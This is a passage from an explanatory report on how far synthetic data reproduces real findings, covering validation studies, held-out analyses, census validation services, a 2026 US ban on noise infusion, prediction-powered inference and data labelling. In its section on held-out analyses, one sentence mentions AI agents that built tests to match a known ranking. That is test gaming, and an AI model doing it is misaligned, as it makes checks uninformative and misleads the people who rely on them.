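The synthetic effect is half the real one, but it passes on two of the measures. Both compare the error with the uncertainty of the real study, so a larger error can pass when that study is smaller.

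In *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?*, Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2026) replicated six published studies this way. Five used the German National Cohort, which follows more than 200,000 people. Their generator was an adversarial random forest, which trains many decision trees to distinguish real records from records with shuffled columns. This sorts the real data into small groups within which the columns look unrelated. To create a record, the generator picks a group and draws a value for each column separately. For each study, the researchers trained 100 generators and drew 20 files from each.

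They first synthesized every column of each study's data set. For two studies they also made a reduced file with only the variables the analysis needed, in their final form. The table shows the average overlap of confidence intervals, where 1 is perfect. The sixth study, on body fat, compared histograms, which matched closely.

| Study | People | Columns, full file | Overlap, full file | Columns, reduced file | Overlap, reduced file |
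|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 98,332 | 7 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Early heart attacks | 1,713 | 12 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Children's activity | 262 | 28 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Loneliness | 113,527 | 47 | 0.29 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 101,570 | 19 | 0.71 | 8 | 0.95 |

Kapar and colleagues conclude that the synthetic results consistently agreed with the original findings. That is fair for most of the analyses, but agreement was poor for the full loneliness file, especially on the effects of sex and of having a partner. The low overlap is partly due to the file's size. With 113,527 people the confidence intervals are narrow, so even a small error can reduce the overlap, whereas the intervals for the 262 children are wide. The synthetic figures are also medians over 2,000 files, while a user normally receives one file or a few.

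The reduced files did much better, which supports tailoring. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate when an analyst adds columns together. The loneliness study used a depression score that sums nine questions. If each answer has a variance of 1 and each pair a correlation of 0.5, the sum has a variance of 9 + 72 × 0.5 = 45. If the generator weakens every correlation to 0.4, the variance is 37.8 and the standard deviation is 8% too small. A generator that models the sum as a single column avoids this error. Kapar and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the scores was closer to the real one in the reduced file.

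Dropping columns is also a relatively safe way to tune, because a researcher who wants to study one of the nine depression questions will notice at once that it is missing. The sociologist with the income file, by contrast, gets a wrong correlation and no warning. The relationships among the columns left in a reduced file can still be wrong. Kapar and colleagues recommend reducing the file whenever possible, but note that a data provider who shares files for privacy reasons would have to prepare the variables for each purpose.

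### Analyses left out of the tuning

Checking a synthetic file on the analysis it was tuned for reveals little about how it performs on others. The maker can test this directly by listing analyses that users might plausibly run, setting some aside at random, tuning the file without looking at them, and then running them on both the real and the synthetic data. In the income example, setting aside the correlation between degrees and long hours would have exposed the error, because its sign is reversed in the synthetic data.

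If a share p of all the analyses on the list comes out wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen ones all pass is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If 10% of analyses go wrong (p) and 30 are checked (k), the chance that all of them pass is 4%. Thirty passes are therefore good evidence that fewer than one analysis in ten goes wrong, provided that the listed analyses resemble those users will run. If the maker adjusts the generator after a failure, the failed analysis can no longer serve as a check, and the maker needs a new one. The AI agents that built tests to match a known ranking showed how quickly repeated adjustment makes a check uninformative.

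The maker also has to be careful about publishing the outcome of a check, because anyone who knows the synthetic result and its exact error can calculate the real result. If the file is confidential, the maker may be able to publish only a pass or fail, and even that reveals a little.

Published conclusions make good left-out analyses, because people other than the generator's developers chose them. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes one such measure, *epistemic parity*, which is the extent to which synthetic versions of public data reproduce the findings of peer-reviewed papers. Kapar and colleagues' full files also come close to providing such a test, since nobody tuned the generator to the six studies. But each file contained only the columns in that study's data set, so the choice of variables was already tailored to the study.

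The most revealing test comes from two employees of the US Census Bureau, Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*. They examined the SIPP Synthetic Beta, a fully synthetic version of a survey of household income linked to tax and benefit records. The bureau had built it for many unknown uses, and Stanley and Totty ran typical economic analyses on both the synthetic and the confidential file. They compared 94 regression coefficients:

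| Conclusion from the synthetic file | Coefficients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the real file | 59 | 63% |
| Missed a real relationship | 31 | 33% |
| Found a relationship that the real file does not show | 2 | 2% |
| Found a relationship in the opposite direction | 2 | 2% |

The median error was 8% for descriptive statistics such as means and medians, and 24% for regressions and similar models. Without one study of disability insurance, the median error for the models falls to 12%.

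The results that failed tended to depend on changes in one person's earnings over time. They were much weaker in the synthetic file, probably because the bureau had mainly modelled the level of earnings in each year. Suppose earnings have a variance of 1 every year and a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next. The variance of the yearly change is then 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If the correlation in the synthetic data is 0.8, the variance of the change doubles to 0.4, even though earnings in each year look right.

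The worst results came from analyses that added outside data to the file. Their real and synthetic estimates had virtually no association. A generator can't preserve a relationship with a column that wasn't in its training data. If someone merges local unemployment rates into a synthetic file, the rates will be related to earnings only through the file's other columns.

Freiman, Totty and Dajani describe a newer and far larger test in *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*. Their prototype uses decision trees to generate a synthetic version of the bureau's main annual household survey. To test it, they are building a bank of thousands of statistics, about 1,700 of them from models. For the statistics that the existing public sample can also produce, the synthetic file led to the same conclusion as the internal data 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the public sample,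 which the bureau already blurs for confidentiality. Almost 300 of the modelled statistics can't be produced from the public sample. Freiman and colleagues do not say whether they also used the bank to improve the generator. If they did, the 90% figure partly reflects analyses the generator was tuned for.

None of these teams tuned a generator to one analysis and then measured the damage to analyses they had deliberately left out. The evidence on left-out analyses therefore comes mostly from generators with broad aims, which should do less harm than narrowly tuned ones.

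### When to avoid synthetic data

Even a good test covers only the analyses the maker ran, and users will run others. Kulynych and colleagues say that findings from those other analyses are in "epistemic limbo". In a few cases, a mathematical proof can limit the error in an untested analysis. For example, if tables of a few columns match closely between the real and synthetic data, the proof limits how much worse a logistic regression can do when trained on the synthetic data instead of the real data. Such limits are hard to derive for more complex analyses.

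For each of the three uses of synthetic data, the authors ask what evidence could show that it worked, and advise against the use where there is none:

| Use | Evidence of success | When to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a stand-in for private data | Close results for every intended analysis, from a generator built for them | The uses are open-ended and the conclusions must be valid |
| Adding records to a training set | Fewer errors on labelled real cases from the place of use | No such cases exist |
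| Making an estimate more precise | A method with proven error margins | Only ordinary formulas are available |

Their main example for the first row is the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for reusing health records in research, public health and drug development. Its uses are too varied to list in advance, so they recommend secure computing facilities or controlled access to the real records. For the second row, a few hundred labelled cases can be enough for testing even when they are too few for training.

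They accept synthetic data for exploring ideas, as long as users know that the results carry no guarantee. They also praise the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau added calibrated noise and protected the accuracy of a chosen set of population counts, so users could rely on those counts.

The rule against open-ended sharing is strict, given that Kapar and colleagues reproduced most of their findings with an untuned generator. But they could tell which findings had survived only by checking the real data. Stanley and Totty's figure of 63% shows how risky it can be to assume that the next analysis will hold up too.

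### Rerunning an analysis on the real data

A validation service removes the need for that assumption. The researcher develops a program on the synthetic file, and the agency runs it on the real one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* sets out how this worked for the SIPP file as of July 2025:

1. The researcher applies for access, and staff generally approve a feasible project within five business days.
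2. The researcher downloads four synthetic files and writes a program that runs on them without errors.
3. Staff run the program on the confidential data, check that the output exposes nobody, and email the results.

The service is free, but the bureau limits how much output it will validate for each project. A simple request takes at least seven business days. The bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish unvalidated results and, without validation, does not guarantee that the file is valid for any research purpose. It gives a similar warning about its synthetic file on businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Analytic Validity* explains that checking every possible relationship in that file has not been feasible.

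Validation catches any wrong number that a researcher submits, whatever the file was tuned for, but it can't catch errors in analyses that nobody submits. In Stanley and Totty's comparison, the synthetic file's typical failure was to hide a relationship that exists. A researcher who sees no effect in the synthetic data may drop the question, and the agency then never gets to correct the mistake. Users of such a service should therefore submit their main question even if the synthetic answer is disappointing. Stanley and Totty point out that this way of working benefits science, because researchers who settle their method before they see the real results have less opportunity to adjust it until something is significant.

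The service also takes a lot of staff time. Programs often broke on the bureau's computers, and employees checked code and output by hand. Presentation slides from the IRS, the US tax authority, describe an automated alternative that adds noise to each result instead of relying on staff to review it. Its developers finished a working prototype in early 2024.

In the United States, the rules for such data changed in 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated June 4, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in their statistical products. They must instead protect confidentiality by publishing coarser figures or, as a last resort, by withholding some. The order does not mention synthetic data, but in August the Census Bureau stated in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*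 (2026) that the ban covers such data. The ban also covers the kind of noise that Kulynych and colleagues had praised four months earlier.

The ban has exceptions. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the bureau still allows synthetic files for testing and validating code, provided they are not the final product. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) also reports that programmers may use them to write code for a validation server. The ban does not affect files the bureau has already published. Neither the order nor the bureau's August statement mentions the SIPP file or its validation service. The fully synthetic household survey can hardly replace the public sample under these rules.

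The permitted role is the least dangerous one for users of tuned data, because the published numbers come from the real records. Hart reports that the bureau's leaders also argued that users can see the effects of coarsening and withholding more easily than those of noise. A column missing from a reduced file is also easier to see. But the loss of detail falls mostly on small areas and small groups, and Jarosz and colleagues report that the bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year data from its main household survey. They add that audience members at an August panel with the bureau's leaders objected that the order had bypassed the usual public and expert review. Researchers had criticised the synthetic alternative too. *The shortcomings of synthetic census microdata* argues that replacing the public sample with synthetic records threatens a cornerstone of social science.

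### Combining a small real sample with many synthetic values

A researcher with some real measurements can correct an estimate without an agency's help. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. It applies when the researcher has model-supplied values for many people and true values for a few of them.

Call the true value Y and the model's value f. For n people the researcher has both, and for another N people only f. The estimate of the mean of Y is

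θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average of the model's values. The second is the model's average error, measured on the people whose true values are known. If the two groups are independent random samples from the same population and the model did not train on the n people, the squared standard error is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

In the blood pressure survey, 80% of people are young, with a mean of 120, and 20% are old, with a mean of 150. Readings in each group have a standard deviation of 10, and the true overall mean is 126. For 10,000 people, a model assigns 120 to every young person and 135 to every old one. The researcher measures the blood pressure of 200 other people, whose averages happen to match the population's exactly.

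| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 real readings alone | 126.0 | 123.8 to 128.2 |
| All 10,200 values treated as real | 123.1 | 122.9 to 123.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 126.0 | 124.4 to 127.6 |

Treating the model's values as real readings gives a very narrow interval around the wrong answer. Prediction-powered inference averages the model's values, which gives 123, and adds the average error of 3. Its interval is 25% narrower than the one from the real readings alone, and as narrow as about 360 real readings would give.

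A developer who added 3 to every record also corrected the overall mean, but left the young with a mean of 123. Prediction-powered inference leaves the records unchanged and calculates a new correction for each estimate. For the mean of the old, it uses the 40 old people in the real sample. The model's values for them are too low by 15 on average, so the corrected mean is 135 + 15 = 150, which is right. The interval is no narrower than one calculated from the 40 real readings alone, because the model assigned all old people the same value and so added no information about differences between them.

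How much the synthetic values help depends on how well they track the real ones. A later version of the method multiplies the model's values by a factor chosen to minimise the error. With unlimited synthetic values, the variance is then

(1 − ρ²) · Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between real and model values. For discernment in the South Korean survey, the best fine-tuned model had a correlation of 0.37 with real people. At that level, an unlimited supply of free synthetic answers is worth only about 16% more real respondents.

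Kulynych and colleagues point out further limits. The method covers means, quantiles and some regressions, but not every analysis a researcher may want. It suits data on real people in which a model fills in a missing value, and researchers have only recently begun to study similar guarantees for entirely synthetic people. It may not improve the estimate if the model is poor. Kulynych and colleagues also report that the method has already been useful in clinical trials, where Poulet and colleagues filled in outcomes with a model, applied a variant of the method, and gained statistical power while keeping the estimate valid.

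The real sample also has to be representative. If the 200 people with measured blood pressure were volunteers from a gym, the correction would describe the model's error for people who exercise.

### Labels

Users who cannot access the real data depend on what the maker of the synthetic data discloses. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, advises anyone creating or sharing synthetic data to state at least their intended use, how they were made, whether they are fully or partly synthetic, their level of fidelity, and their limitations. Researchers who publish results from synthetic data should explain why they chose them over the original data and why they suited the research question. The authority warns that using synthetic data beyond their purpose "without care and caution" is likely to make results less accurate and valid, and it holds makers and users jointly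 responsible for preventing this.

A label can meet this minimum and still be of little help. An honest label for the income file might state that the intended use is predicting income, that the generator was rewarded for prediction, and that each column, taken alone, matches the real data. The sociologist would have reason to be careful, but could not tell that the correlation between degrees and hours has the wrong sign. A more useful label would list the analyses the maker tuned for, the analyses left out of tuning and their outcomes, and the relationships that nobody checked.

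A description of how the generator works can be even more valuable. Stanley and Totty recommend publishing information about the models behind a synthetic file, so that researchers can judge whether their own analysis fits them. Several of the errors in earlier examples would have been easy to avoid with one more sentence:

- "The generator draws recovery from age and sex only" tells an analyst of the hospital file that it contains no treatment effect.
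- "A coin flip assigned the treatment" rules out studying doctors' decisions.
- "We multiplied the odds of diabetes by 24" lets a health department convert the predicted risks back.

Producers of synthetic data also need to disclose deliberate corrections. The UK Statistics Authority notes that removing a bias from synthetic data distorts them and lowers their fidelity. A file in which men and women earn the same may suit the developer of a hiring tool, but a researcher studying pay gaps needs to know that the gap was removed.
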